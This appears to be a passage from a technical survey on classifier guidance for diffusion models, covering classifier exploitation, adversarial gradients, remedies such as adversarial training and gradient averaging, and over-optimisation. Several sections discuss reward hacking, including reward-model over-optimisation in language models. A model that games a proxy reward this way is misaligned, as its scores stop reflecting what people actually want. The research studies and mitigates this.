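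Classifier exploitation occurs when guidance follows a misleading gradient to samples that score higher but are no more acceptable to people. It results from the search for higher scores, whereas an off-distribution error exists whether or not anyone follows the gradient. The two often occur together because exploitation soon produces samples that don't resemble the labelled ones.

### A vanishing loss with a constant gradient error

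Sahu and colleagues prove that such ripples are possible for almost any labelling problem. Their theorem requires only that the label's probability is differentiable and that some samples with the label could also have received another one. Under these conditions, there are classifiers whose KL error (the average KL divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities) shrinks to zero while their gradient error doesn't. The gradient error is the squared distance between the correct and learned guidance terms, averaged over samples with the desired label.

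In Sahu and colleagues' numerical example, each sample consists of 50 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Only the first number, x_1, affects the label, with P(good) = 0.5 + 0.3 · tanh(x_1), which lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Wherever this probability is below 0.7, they multiply it by 1 + δ · sin(n · x_1). They raise the frequency n from 10 to 1,000 while reducing the amplitude δ, and measure both errors on 10,000 samples.

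| Ripple height δ | Error | n = 10 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | KL error | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1/n | Gradient error | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1/√n | KL error | 2 × 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| 1/√n | Gradient error | 4 | 300 |

The gradient error depends on the product of height and speed, which stays at 1 when δ = 1/n. The error of 0.34 is larger than the average square of the correct guidance term, which is about 0.18. A classifier with a constant output, which gives no guidance, would therefore have been closer to the correct gradient than the one with a KL error of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

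When δ = 1/√n, the reported KL error falls tenfold while the gradient error grows about 75-fold. The KL error of a small ripple is proportional to δ², which falls a hundredfold, so the true drop is probably larger than tenfold. Sahu and colleagues also compared ripples that shrink at four different rates, at equal KL error. These ripples have about the same height and differ only in how fast they oscillate, and the slowest had the smallest gradient error.

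These classifiers are constructed examples, and ordinary training may never produce anything like them. A regular ripple would also do less harm than its gradient error suggests. A sampler that adds fresh noise would usually jump over one or more crests of the toy ripple at each step, so successive errors would have unrelated signs and largely cancel. Errors that keep pointing in the same direction are more dangerous because they accumulate.

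Sahu and colleagues compared two trained noise-aware classifiers for handwritten digits. Both used the same architecture and 60,000 training images, but one had smooth activation functions and the other had functions with kinks. Their accuracies were nearly equal (86.7% and 86.1%), as were their cross-entropy losses (0.4013 and 0.4018). The smooth classifier had smaller gradients, and guidance with it produced the requested digit more often, according to a third classifier trained separately on clean images. The activation functions may have affected more than smoothness, but the difference in steering could not be predicted from the losses.

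### When a low loss is enough

For sufficiently smooth classifiers, Sahu and colleagues prove that a low loss does imply an accurate gradient. If the KL error at noise level t is at most ε², then

gradient error ≤ C · ε · (d + logarithmic terms) / ((1 − α_t) · P(good))

where d is the number of values in a sample and C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The values must be bounded, as pixel values are. The logarithm of the classifier's output must be twice differentiable, with a slope and curvature not much greater than the limits that hold for the correct r_t. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that typical deep networks may violate part of this condition.

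The bound shrinks with ε, while the KL error shrinks with ε², so halving the gradient error can require a fourfold reduction in the KL error. Sahu and colleagues construct a case in which the gradient error shrinks no faster than this, so no better general rate is possible.

Dividing by P(good) makes little difference when faults are occasional. With watermarks on 11.4% of church images, it raises the bound by a factor of 1.13. If only one sample in a thousand were good, the factor would be 1,000, and the theorem would apply only to classifiers with a KL error below 5 × 10⁻⁷. Filtering takes the most computation when good samples are rare, so the guarantee is weakest where steering would save the most.

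Another limitation is that the theorem averages the gradient error over correctly distributed samples, meaning noised versions of samples that people would accept. Overshoot or earlier gradient errors can push guided samples outside that distribution. Exploitation happens there, and the theorem's average does not measure the gradient error at those samples.

Sahu and colleagues also bound the KL divergence between the finished samples and those a perfect classifier would give at the same ω. For ω above 1, this reference follows the usual scaled rule, so the bound doesn't measure the distance to p(x) · r(x)^ω. The gradient error contributes a term proportional to ω² / P(good)^ω. Going from ω = 1 to ω = 5 multiplies this term by about 40 for the churches and about 2,600 for the tench (31.4% good). Actual errors may grow much less, since these are upper limits. A small enough bound would show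 that the sampler stays close to this reference, but there is no reason to expect one with only a few dozen labels.

Sahu and colleagues fitted smooth classifiers to two bell-shaped clusters in 50 dimensions, using between 200 and 5,000 samples, and both errors fell together as the number of samples grew. They left out smaller training sets because the fit became unreliable.

### Adversarial gradients

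An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Such changes work because many tiny effects add up. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values. Suppose that the classifier's logit changes by 0.001 for each unit of change in any one of them. Changing every value by 0.01 in the favourable direction raises the logit by

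196,608 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1.97

which takes the output from 0.5 to 0.88. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the logit by only 0.004. The classifier can therefore be accurate on new images, and even on slightly noisy ones, while its gradient leads to changes that nobody would see.

Guidance follows the classifier's gradient with respect to its input, as the usual adversarial attack does. An attacker wants to raise the classifier's output without improving the sample, while guidance is meant to improve it, but following the gradient can lead to either result. The diffusion model's own score opposes meaningless changes, but a high guidance strength can outweigh it.

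In the failed run that Shen and colleagues attribute to adversarial gradients, the loss fell to a low level, but the image did not show the requested indigo bird. Someone watching only the loss would have counted the run as a success. Shen and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

They also removed the diffusion model and generated images using only the gradients of several classifiers. Starting from a random background, they took 1,000 gradient steps towards "cock" or "goldfinch". The gradients of a ResNet-50 trained on clean images produced nothing recognisable, while those of a noise-aware classifier produced images resembling the target. A classifier trained to resist attacks gave the most vivid images.

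When guidance uses the denoised estimate, its gradient passes back through the diffusion network, which provides some protection that this test lacks. Backward guidance also lacks that protection, and its gradient ascent works essentially as an attack does, so it is probably the part of universal guidance most exposed to exploitation.

### How noise smooths the gradient

Noise-aware training discourages the steep slopes that attacks rely on. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 would randomly shift the logit by about 0.35, which raises the training loss. The classifier can lower its loss by relying less on individual pixels and more on patterns that survive the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the shift is only 0.004, so the same change would barely lower the loss.

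Shen and colleagues make the effect precise for functions that are averaged over noise. Take any function with values between 0 and C, however jagged, and average it over normal noise with standard deviation σ. The slope of the result is at most

C · √(2/π) / σ

For a probability, C is 1. If σ² = 1 − α_t, the limit is 1.0 at α_t = 0.36, 8.0 at α_t = 0.99 and 80 at α_t = 0.9999, so the protection disappears as the sample becomes clean. The slope also can't change faster than 2C/σ² per unit of distance. (The proposition gives 2C/σ, but its proof leads to σ².)

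Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies sin(nx) by e^(−n²σ²/2), which removes fast ripples almost completely. For the ripple with n = 1,000, σ = 0.01 gives a factor of e^(−50).

A real noise-aware classifier falls short of this ideal. The correct r_t averages over the clean samples compatible with x_t, which is a slightly different average, and a trained network only approximates r_t. Noise makes exploitation harder but doesn't rule it out, since the counterexample of Sahu and colleagues also applies to noise-aware classifiers.

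Measurements on trained networks support the distinction between verdicts and gradients. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compares two classifiers trained to recognise faces labelled "female" in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. One was trained on clean images and the other on noised ones. When the clean-trained classifier was given noisy images directly, its accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the noise levels. Giving it denoised estimates instead restored high accuracy over much of the range. But its gradient still changed more between neighbouring noise levels than the noise-trained classifier's did, even with the same clean image and the same noise at both levels.

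### Training the classifier to resist attacks

One remedy is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images with their correct labels. It then has to rely on features that small changes can't easily imitate. Kawar and colleagues combined this with noise-aware training on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels:

1. Take a labelled image and noise it to a random level t.
2. Change the noisy image in up to seven gradient steps so as to raise the classifier's loss, staying within a distance of 0.5 from where it started. Stop as soon as the classifier gets it wrong.
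3. Train the classifier on the changed image with the original label.

A distance of 0.5 spread evenly over all 49,152 values changes each by about 0.002. Stopping early matters because a full attack on top of heavy noise would overwhelm the classifier at the start of training.

Kawar and colleagues steered a model that already used class labels. They compared their robust classifier with Dhariwal and Nichol's ordinary one, each at its best guidance strength. Precision measures the share of generated images that look real.

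| Guidance | ω | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
| Robust classifier | 1 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

The robust classifier has lower recall because its guidance strength is higher. At ω = 1 the ordinary classifier has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.53, so the robust one is better on both. The robust classifier improves FID only slightly, and barely at all on CIFAR-10 (7.58, against 7.62 for the ordinary classifier and 7.67 without guidance).

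Human judgements are more convincing. Kawar and colleagues generated 200 pairs of images with the same class and random seed, one guided by the robust classifier and one by the ordinary classifier, and asked people which was more realistic and closer to the description. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier's image, 32.4% favoured the ordinary classifier's, and the rest expressed no preference. When only answers with a preference are counted, the majority favoured the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. The gain is moderate, as one might expect when the ordinary classifier is already noise-aware.

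Part of the theoretical case for this method is weaker than it looks. Kawar and colleagues cite a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that a network's gradients can change arbitrarily while its loss stays the same. The proof adds the same function to the logits of all classes. That function cancels when the network converts logits into probabilities, so the gradient of the log probability, which guidance uses, doesn't change. The ripples of Sahu and colleagues do change this gradient, so they are a better argument for the same conclusion. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) also relies on the older argument to justify training its guiding classifier against attacks.

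*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning. It treats reward hacking as an adversarial attack and takes gradients from a flattened reward model, which is less sensitive to small changes in its input and weights. Because the method changes the generator, its results don't directly apply to a frozen sampler.

### Averaging over altered copies

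Unlike adversarial training, averaging gradients doesn't require a new classifier. At each step, Shen and colleagues make ten copies of the denoised estimate with random alterations, such as shifts, changes of size or colour, and blanked-out patches. They then run the classifier on each copy and average the gradients. A pattern that fools the classifier only at one exact position loses most of its effect when the image shifts by a few pixels, but removing a watermark still improves the score. They argue that averaging over plain noise would need far too many copies because noise can vary in so many more ways than these alterations.

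The extra computation is small because the classifier is much smaller than the diffusion network. Ten copies raised the time per step from 0.541 to 0.571 seconds.

Shen and colleagues report scores only for this averaging combined with an adaptive step size. The combination improved on FreeDoM, the method they started from. In sketch-guided face generation, FID fell from 52.2 to 41.3, and the faces matched the sketches more closely. When text guided an ImageNet model, the score for agreement with the text rose from 25.9 to 27.7. One version of CLIP, a network that compares images with text, supplied the gradient, and a larger version computed the score, which makes it harder for adversarial images to score well. The only evidence for the averaging alone is the drawing test, in which it made the ResNet-50's gradients show some of the target's colour and shape.

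For good/bad labels, the alterations must not change the verdict. Shifting a church photograph is harmless, but blanking out a patch may hide the watermark. Changing the brightness could make a bedroom that was too dark acceptable, and shifting a structural design could detach it from its supports.

### Averaging over successive steps

Gradients can also be averaged over sampling steps. *GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald et al., 2024) measured how much the guidance direction changed between steps, using a diffusion model trained on synthetic pictures of four kinds of sports ball. When a classifier trained on clean samples was applied to the noisy image, successive guidance terms were almost at right angles, as random directions in a high-dimensional space would be, whereas with a noise-aware classifier they mostly pointed the same way.

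They then tried two remedies. One was the denoised estimate. The other was ADAM, an optimisation method that keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The table gives the share of images showing the requested ball:

| Classifier | Neither | Denoised estimate | ADAM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images | 15.6% | 39.1% | 15.6% | 85.9% |
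| Noise-aware | 96.9% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 78.1% |

ADAM alone made the clean-sample classifier's gradients steadier but no more useful, because averaging removes errors that vary from step to step but not consistent ones. Steadying the gradients helped only once the denoised estimate made them meaningful. Both remedies harmed the noise-aware classifier, whose gradients were already good. Each percentage comes from only 64 images, so small differences mean little, but the rise from 15.6% to 85.9% is far too large to be chance.

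The 2025 study by Vaeth and colleagues replaced ADAM with a simple moving average of the gradients g_t:

m_t = 0.99 · m_{t+1} + 0.01 · g_t

The sampler uses m_t as its guidance term. On CelebA, the clean-sample classifier failed completely when no remedy was applied. With the denoised estimate and the moving average, it reached an FID of 13.9 against real images of the target class, better than the noise-aware classifier at any strength tested. The same procedure improved FID by 7.5 points on a higher-resolution face dataset, using a diffusion model trained by others.

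The average starts at zero, and the researchers deliberately left out the usual correction for this. With a constant gradient, guidance would reach only 10% of its full strength after 10 of the 400 steps, and 63% after 100. The method thus also weakens guidance in the early, noisy steps, when gradients are least reliable. Some of its benefit may come from this slow start, which a simple schedule for ω could provide without averaging.

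Recurrence, which Yoon and colleagues used throughout, may also counter exploitation. Shen and colleagues point out that adding noise makes a corrupted sample harder to distinguish from a correct one. At the noisiest steps of a typical schedule, a single repeat makes the distributions of two samples overlap by about 73% if the samples are 0.1 apart, but only about 8% if they are 0.5 apart. Repeats can therefore erase faint patterns but not larger changes, and in the last steps they add too little noise to erase much.

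### When a classifier also does the scoring

Ho and Salimans questioned the evidence for classifier guidance more generally. FID and the Inception score, another common measure of image quality, both rely on an image classifier. If guidance acts as an attack on image classifiers, it could improve these scores without improving the images.

Their classifier-free guidance was partly a response to this doubt. It uses no classifier gradients, yet it lowered FID on ImageNet from 7.27 to 2.43 and nearly doubled the Inception score, from 82 to 158. Such gains are possible without an adversarial attack, though classifier guidance may still rely on one in some cases. The human survey by Kawar and colleagues is more direct evidence that classifier guidance produces better images.

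The problem can be worse with good/bad labels, because the classifier that supplies the gradient is also the most convenient tool for checking the results, and it will count every exploited sample as a success. Both studies by Vaeth and colleagues measured accuracy with the guiding classifier. In the experiment on higher-resolution faces, it classified more than 99% of images as "female", but the researchers observed that male faces had changed only slightly, towards what the classifier treats as female features. Their FID measurements don't have this weakness, because they come from a different network.

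A separately trained classifier is a better check. When Khilar corrected a model's mix of objects, the guiding classifier measured more than three times as much improvement as an independent one. But two classifiers trained on the same few dozen images may share weaknesses, so human judgements remain the safest test.

### What is known for a few dozen labels

Of these experiments, only those by Yoon and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues used classifiers trained on small sets of human labels. People also judged the results, so samples that exploited the classifier could not pass as successes. The share of generated church images with a watermark fell by more than 90%, so the gradients mostly led to real changes. We can't tell from the counts how many of the remaining failures came from exploitation.

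The remedies were developed with classifiers trained on far more data. Kawar and colleagues trained on more than a million images and Vaeth and colleagues on between 28,000 and 160,000 for their face classifiers, while Shen and colleagues used ready-made networks. It can only be inferred that the same methods would help a classifier trained on 60 images. The need may well be greater with so few labels, because they leave most of the classifier's possible gradients undetermined. But adversarial training might also make it harder to learn a subtle fault from so few examples. Starting from a pretrained network that already resists adversarial attacks, like the one Shen and colleagues used in their drawing test, would avoid adversarial training on the small labelled set, though the resistance might not survive retraining on the new labels.

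Exact rejection sampling provides a baseline for measuring exploitation because it uses a clean-sample classifier's verdicts but never its gradient. If high-scoring guided samples fail human inspection more often than rejection samples with equally high scores, the classifier's errors on ordinary samples can't explain the difference. Something in the guidance must have led the sampler to images that the classifier overrates.

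## Over-optimisation: when more guidance makes samples worse

Even exact rejection sampling can produce worse samples as the guidance strength ω rises. If the classifier overrates some bad samples, a high enough ω makes them more likely to be selected than good ones.

As ω increases, the classifier's average output and the share of samples that people accept when they judge them afresh often both rise at first. Over-optimisation is the range of ω in which the classifier's output keeps rising while human acceptance falls.

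### An example with a perfect sampler

Suppose 88% of base samples are good and the classifier gives them r = 0.9. Another 11% are bad and get r = 0.1. The remaining 1% are also bad, but the classifier gives them r = 0.99. With a threshold of 0.5, this classifier labels 99% of base samples correctly.

Now let exact rejection sampling draw from p(x) · r(x)^ω. This rules out both overshoot and misleading gradients.

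| ω | Bad samples | Average classifier output | KL divergence from the base distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.813 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.6% | 0.890 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 1.8% | 0.902 | 0.118 |
| 10 | 2.9% | 0.903 | 0.126 |
| 20 | 7.1% | 0.906 | 0.190 |
| 50 | 57% | 0.951 | 2.004 |

Each unit of ω divides the ratio of obvious faults to good samples by nine, so by ω = 2 obvious faults make up 0.15% of the output. But each unit also multiplies the ratio of fooling samples to good ones by 1.1 (0.99 / 0.9), so that ratio doubles every 7.3 units. The total share of bad samples reaches its minimum of 1.47% at ω ≈ 2.4.

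Under exact sampling, the average of log r changes with ω at a rate equal to the variance of log r, which is never negative. Someone who watches only the classifier therefore sees steady improvement, even when more than half of the samples are bad. The KL divergence barely reveals the problem either. Between ω = 2 and ω = 10, the share of bad samples nearly doubles, but the divergence rises only from 0.109 to 0.126, because a group that makes up 1% of samples can triple without changing the whole distribution much.

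A classifier trained on a few dozen labels is most likely to miss rare faults. If 0.1% of base samples were bad but fooled the classifier, a training set of 30 bad images would have a 78% chance of containing none of them. Raising ω would then reduce the share of bad samples until ω ≈ 3.4, after which the share would rise, returning to 12% at ω = 50.

Real guidance may reach the turning point at a lower strength, since overshoot and classifier exploitation can both push samples further towards high scores. Yoon and colleagues combined five classifiers at ω = 2, which amounts to roughly r^10 and would be well past the best value in this example. The faults they counted fell sharply, which suggests that their guidance wasn't far past the turning point. But they tested each variant at only one strength, so their results don't show where that point was.

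An imperfect classifier doesn't always produce this curve. The result depends on whether it scores some bad samples above the good ones. If the fooling samples had r = 0.85, lower than the good ones, the bad share would keep falling and reach 0.64% at ω = 10. If all the bad samples had r = 0.99, the bad share would rise from the start, to 13% at ω = 1. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that found both of these shapes, as well as one in which quality first falls and then recovers.

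### How language-model research measured the curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such curves for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a smaller proxy reward model on its labels. They then optimised a language model against the proxy and recorded the scores from both reward models. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original.

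Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, restate the formula that describes the gold score under reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d), where d = √KL

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and its training set. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It returns to its starting value when d is e times as large, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

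Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, with choosing the best of n outputs, which leaves them frozen. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. But the proxy and gold scores were related in a similar way under both methods, so freezing the weights does not by itself protect against over-optimisation.

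Rafailov and colleagues later observed the pattern in methods that fine-tune a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for language models fine-tuned on rubrics, which are checklists of criteria. On a medical benchmark, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240, then declined while the proxy score rose to 72%. On a science benchmark, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

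Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. They prove that with M pairwise comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average true reward can rise by no more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p = 1, the gain is at most 3.1σ with 60 comparisons and 4.3σ with 6,000, so a hundred times as many labels raise the limit by only 40%. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the limit and risks over-optimising. In the paper's experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square-root-logarithm law explained 97–99% of the variation.

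The proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. But a watermark classifier is useful because it generalises from 30 marked churches to thousands of others. We therefore can't use the formula to convert a number of good/bad labels into a safe ω.

### A dispute about optimising the noise

The clearest dispute about over-optimisation in frozen image models concerns a method related to classifier guidance. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole sampler as a function M that turns noise z into an image. Here z includes the starting noise and the fresh noise added at each of 50 steps. The method, DNO, generates an image, computes the gradient of its reward with respect to z, moves z in that direction and repeats. The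 number of repetitions has the same role as ω in guidance.

Tang and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a black duck and used the image's brightness as the reward. After 50 repetitions, the duck was white. They also tested a toy model that generates points on a ring, where 1,000 repetitions moved every sample off the ring.

They attribute such failures to improbable noise. A diffusion network learns from Gaussian noise and may make large errors on noise that a Gaussian distribution practically never produces, such as a vector of zeros. They therefore cut z into many short pieces and penalise it if the pieces have an average far from zero or an unusual covariance. They repeat the test on random reorderings of z, which makes it more likely to detect hidden patterns.

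They tested the penalty by rewarding brightness in pictures of black animals and darkness in pictures of white ones, using 1,000 random seeds. The reward rose slightly more slowly with the penalty, but the images matched their prompts better according to CLIP and a second image-text model. When they optimised a learned aesthetic score, the penalty stopped two other learned preference scores, HPSv2 and PickScore, from falling. Three minutes of optimisation with the penalty raised the aesthetic score from 5.37 to 7.20, while generating images for ten minutes and keeping the best one reached only 6.53.

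In October 2025, *MIRA* challenged this remedy. It argues that two similar noise vectors can produce very different images, so a constraint on the noise can't keep the images close to the base distribution. The proof uses a simple linear process, x_{t−1} = θ · x_t + noise, in which θ stands in for the network. The KL divergence between the outputs of two starting values z_1 and z_2 is

θ^(2T) · (θ² − 1) / (2σ² · (θ^(2T) − 1)) · (z_1 − z_2)²

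where σ² is the variance of the noise at each step. Over many steps the factor in front approaches (θ² − 1) / (2σ²), which can be arbitrarily large if θ is.

The proof is weaker than the conclusion drawn from it. For any fixed θ, halving the distance between the two starting values still divides the divergence by four. It also concerns the distance from the original noise, whereas Tang and colleagues' penalty measures how plausible the new noise is. A completely different but ordinary noise vector passes their test and should give an ordinary image. The worked example suggests a stronger objection, which is that the 1% of samples that fool the classifier are base samples, so they also come from ordinary noise.

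*MIRA*'s own method subtracts a penalty from the reward that is meant to estimate how far the image distribution has moved. It compares two runs of the sampler, one from the original noise z_0 and one from the optimised noise z:

Σ σ_t² · ( ‖score from z_0‖² − ‖score from z‖² )

This quantity compares only the lengths of the scores, so it can be zero for two different images. It can also be negative, unlike a KL divergence. *MIRA* attributes small negative values to having few samples and leaves the accuracy of the approximation to future work. However, CMMD, a separate measure of the distance between sets of images, does support the method. MIRA's output was 0.063 from a reference set of base images, compared with 0.281 for DNO with the noise penalty.

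The table gives *MIRA*'s results for 45 animal prompts with the aesthetic score as the reward. The prompt match is a CLIP score, and the model GPT-4o judged each method's images against the base model's.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Prompt match | Preferred to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.37 | – | – |
| Best of 50 | 6.11 | 24.1 | 56% |
| DNO with noise penalty | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42% |
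| *MIRA* | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60% |

DNO has by far the highest reward and the lowest win rate, as expected from over-optimisation. But if GPT-4o judged each prompt once, 42% is 19 wins out of 45 and 60% is 27, and chance could explain either difference from 50%. GPT-4o was also told to mark down vivid colours, extreme sharpening and oversaturation, which are typical faults of DNO's images.

A user study provides better evidence. One hundred volunteers chose between images from the two methods, deciding for themselves how much matching the prompt mattered relative to beauty, and preferred *MIRA*'s in 80% of comparisons. On SDXL, a newer image generator, with HPSv2 as the reward, the figure was only 56%. Both methods ran for the full 50 repetitions, and by then DNO's aesthetic score was far higher than *MIRA*'s. The study shows that DNO went too far, but not that *MIRA*'s penalty is better than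 stopping DNO early. A direct test would compare *MIRA* and DNO at the same aesthetic score.

*Spectral Evolution Search*, published in February 2026, also reports that artefacts persist despite the noise penalty. Its evidence is four series of SDXL images optimised for PickScore over 30 steps. The scores rose by 3.0 to 3.8 points while, according to the paper, unnatural texture appeared. No people rated these images.

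Its alternative splits the starting noise into coarse and fine patterns, keeps the fine ones fixed, and searches the coarse ones without gradients. Each round generates ten images and shifts the search towards the noise that produced the five best so far. After 200 images on SDXL, the aesthetic score was 6.55, compared with 6.35 for the best of 200 independent images and 5.22 without search.

To check for reward hacking, *Spectral Evolution Search* optimises one learned score at a time and measures four others. It generally scores higher than rival search methods on those four. But at least three of the five scores are based on CLIP, so they may miss the same flaws. Holding the fine patterns fixed also can't prevent every exploit. An aesthetic score that ignores the prompt may still rate a beautiful landscape above the requested fly, and the two images differ mainly in the coarse patterns.

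These experiments are good evidence that noise optimisation can continue past the point where people prefer its images, even with the penalty. They are much weaker evidence about which constraint is best, because most of the evaluations use learned scores.

### What the remedies change

Lowering ω is the simplest remedy, and the value needn't be exact. In the worked example, the share of bad samples stays below 2% for any ω between about 1.3 and 6. Changing the guidance strength during sampling can correct overshoot, which is a different problem. The correction brings the sampler closer to p(x) · r(x)^ω, but if ω is too high, that target distribution already contains too many overrated samples.

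With exact guidance, adding a KL penalty is equivalent to lowering ω, because the target p(x) · r(x)^ω already includes a KL penalty with weight 1/ω. An added penalty could help an approximate sampler that strays further from the base distribution than its target requires.

Most evidence on KL penalties comes from fine-tuning, where training would otherwise keep moving the model away from its starting point. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned language models, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) fine-tuned image models in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* and found that the penalty mainly delayed reward hacking. At similar rewards, runs with and without the penalty produced images with similar faults, such as missing backgrounds.

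*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 to write legible text in images. The table compares models after 600 training steps. HPSv3 is a learned preference score not used in training.

| Fine-tuning method | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| KL penalty on all samples | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
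| *GARDO* | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

The ordinary penalty protected HPSv3 and diversity, but text accuracy also improved less. The comparison is at equal numbers of steps, not equal accuracy, so this fits Liang and colleagues' finding that the penalty slows optimisation.

*GARDO* applies a stronger penalty to only about 10% of the samples, those that the target reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do. It also favours unusual samples among the good ones and periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the fine-tuned one. In a second task, which rewarded placing the right objects in a scene, *GARDO* scored 0.95 on the target but 9.27 on HPSv3, still below the base model's HPSv3 score. *GARDO* also reports results on five "unseen" scores, but HPSv3 is a fairer test because two of those five come from the models used to choose which samples to penalise.

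A similar check could work with a frozen sampler. If the guiding classifier ranks an image highly and other classifiers don't, the sampler could discard it or a person could review it.

Guiding with several classifiers helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose that, in the worked example, a second classifier catches half of the samples that fool the first and otherwise agrees with it, and that guidance uses the geometric mean of their outputs. At ω = 10, the bad share falls from 2.9% to 1.5%. The turning point moves only from 2.4 to 2.9, because samples that fool both classifiers still become more common relative to good ones as ω rises. Liang and colleagues saw something similar in fine-tuning. Adding a preference score to a reward for correct objects restored the missing backgrounds and delayed reward hacking, but reward hacking still returned after long enough training.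 They conclude that early stopping is still necessary.

Early stopping means ending fine-tuning or noise optimisation before quality declines. In ordinary guidance, every image has to pass through all the noise levels, so the closest equivalent is to stop raising ω. Both require a measure that detects the decline.

### Finding the turning point with fresh labels

The guiding classifier's own score can't show whether guidance has over-optimised the samples. Liang and colleagues steered their fine-tuned models with a noise-aware network that predicts HPSv2.1, then scored the images with HPSv2.1 itself. Guidance scored higher than the best of n samples on one model and lower on the other. These results compare how well the methods raise the reward, but over-optimisation would also raise it.

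The direct solution is to generate images at several strengths, mix them so that the annotator can't tell which is which, and label them. The number of labels needed depends on the difference to be detected. Suppose that 1.5% of images are bad at one strength and 3% at another. A standard test at the 5% significance level should detect the difference 80% of the time. The number of images per strength is then

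n = ( 1.96 · √(2 · 0.0225 · 0.9775) + 0.84 · √(0.015 · 0.985 + 0.03 · 0.97) )² / (0.03 − 0.015)²

where 0.0225 is the average of the two rates. The result is about 1,530 images, of which around 23 would be bad at the better strength and 46 at the worse one. At one image per second, labelling takes 26 minutes for each strength and just over two hours for five. With only 500 images per strength, the test would detect the difference only 36% of the time.

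Detecting larger differences takes far fewer labels. In the worked example, about 205 images per strength are enough to distinguish the 1.5% at ω = 2 from the 7.1% at ω = 20. It therefore makes sense to start with widely spaced strengths and use larger samples only to choose between the best ones.

Another way to check for overrated samples, before applying any guidance, is to generate 10,000 images with the frozen sampler, sort them by classifier score, and label the top 100. In the worked example, nearly all of these would be bad, while a random 100 would contain about one bad image that the classifier overrates. The result would be less extreme with a real classifier, which also gives many good images very high scores, but a higher share of bad images at the top than just below it would still be a clear warning. This check requires more computation than labelling, and it can't find faults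 that only guidance creates.

The strength that looks best also needs a second test. If the true share of bad images were 1.5% at all five strengths, and each were measured on 500 images, the lowest measurement would typically be about 0.9% by chance. A fair estimate requires new images at the chosen strength, with labels that were not used to train the classifier or choose ω. Retraining the classifier with the test labels afterwards may change the best strength.

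## Choosing among samples instead of following the gradient

A sampler can use the classifier to score candidates instead of following its gradient. The simplest method is best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n finished samples.

Choosing among base samples doesn't use the classifier's gradient, which prevents overshoot and the exploitation of misleading gradients. It also prevents drift, because every candidate is an ordinary base sample like those people labelled. But the classifier still misclassifies some base samples, and selection favours the bad ones that it scores too highly.

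### The reach and cost of best-of-n

Best-of-n can make a sample at most n times as common as it is in the base distribution, because each of the n draws has the same chance of producing it. The KL divergence from the base distribution has a limit as well. Let u be the share of base samples that score lower than a given sample. For a random base sample, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n it has density n · u^(n−1), so the average of log u is −1/n and

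KL = average of log( n · u^(n−1) ) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Ties between scores make the divergence smaller, so this is an upper limit. The limit is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

If a share g of base samples is good, a distribution that contains only good samples has a KL divergence of at least log(1/g). The table compares two values of g, assuming a perfect classifier:

| | One sample in three is good | One in a thousand is good |
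|---|---|---|
| KL divergence needed for only good samples | 1.10 | 6.91 |
| Chance that 16 draws include a good one | 99.8% | 1.6% |
| Average draws until the first good one | 3 | 1,000 |
| Draws for a 95% chance of a good one | 8 | 2,995 |

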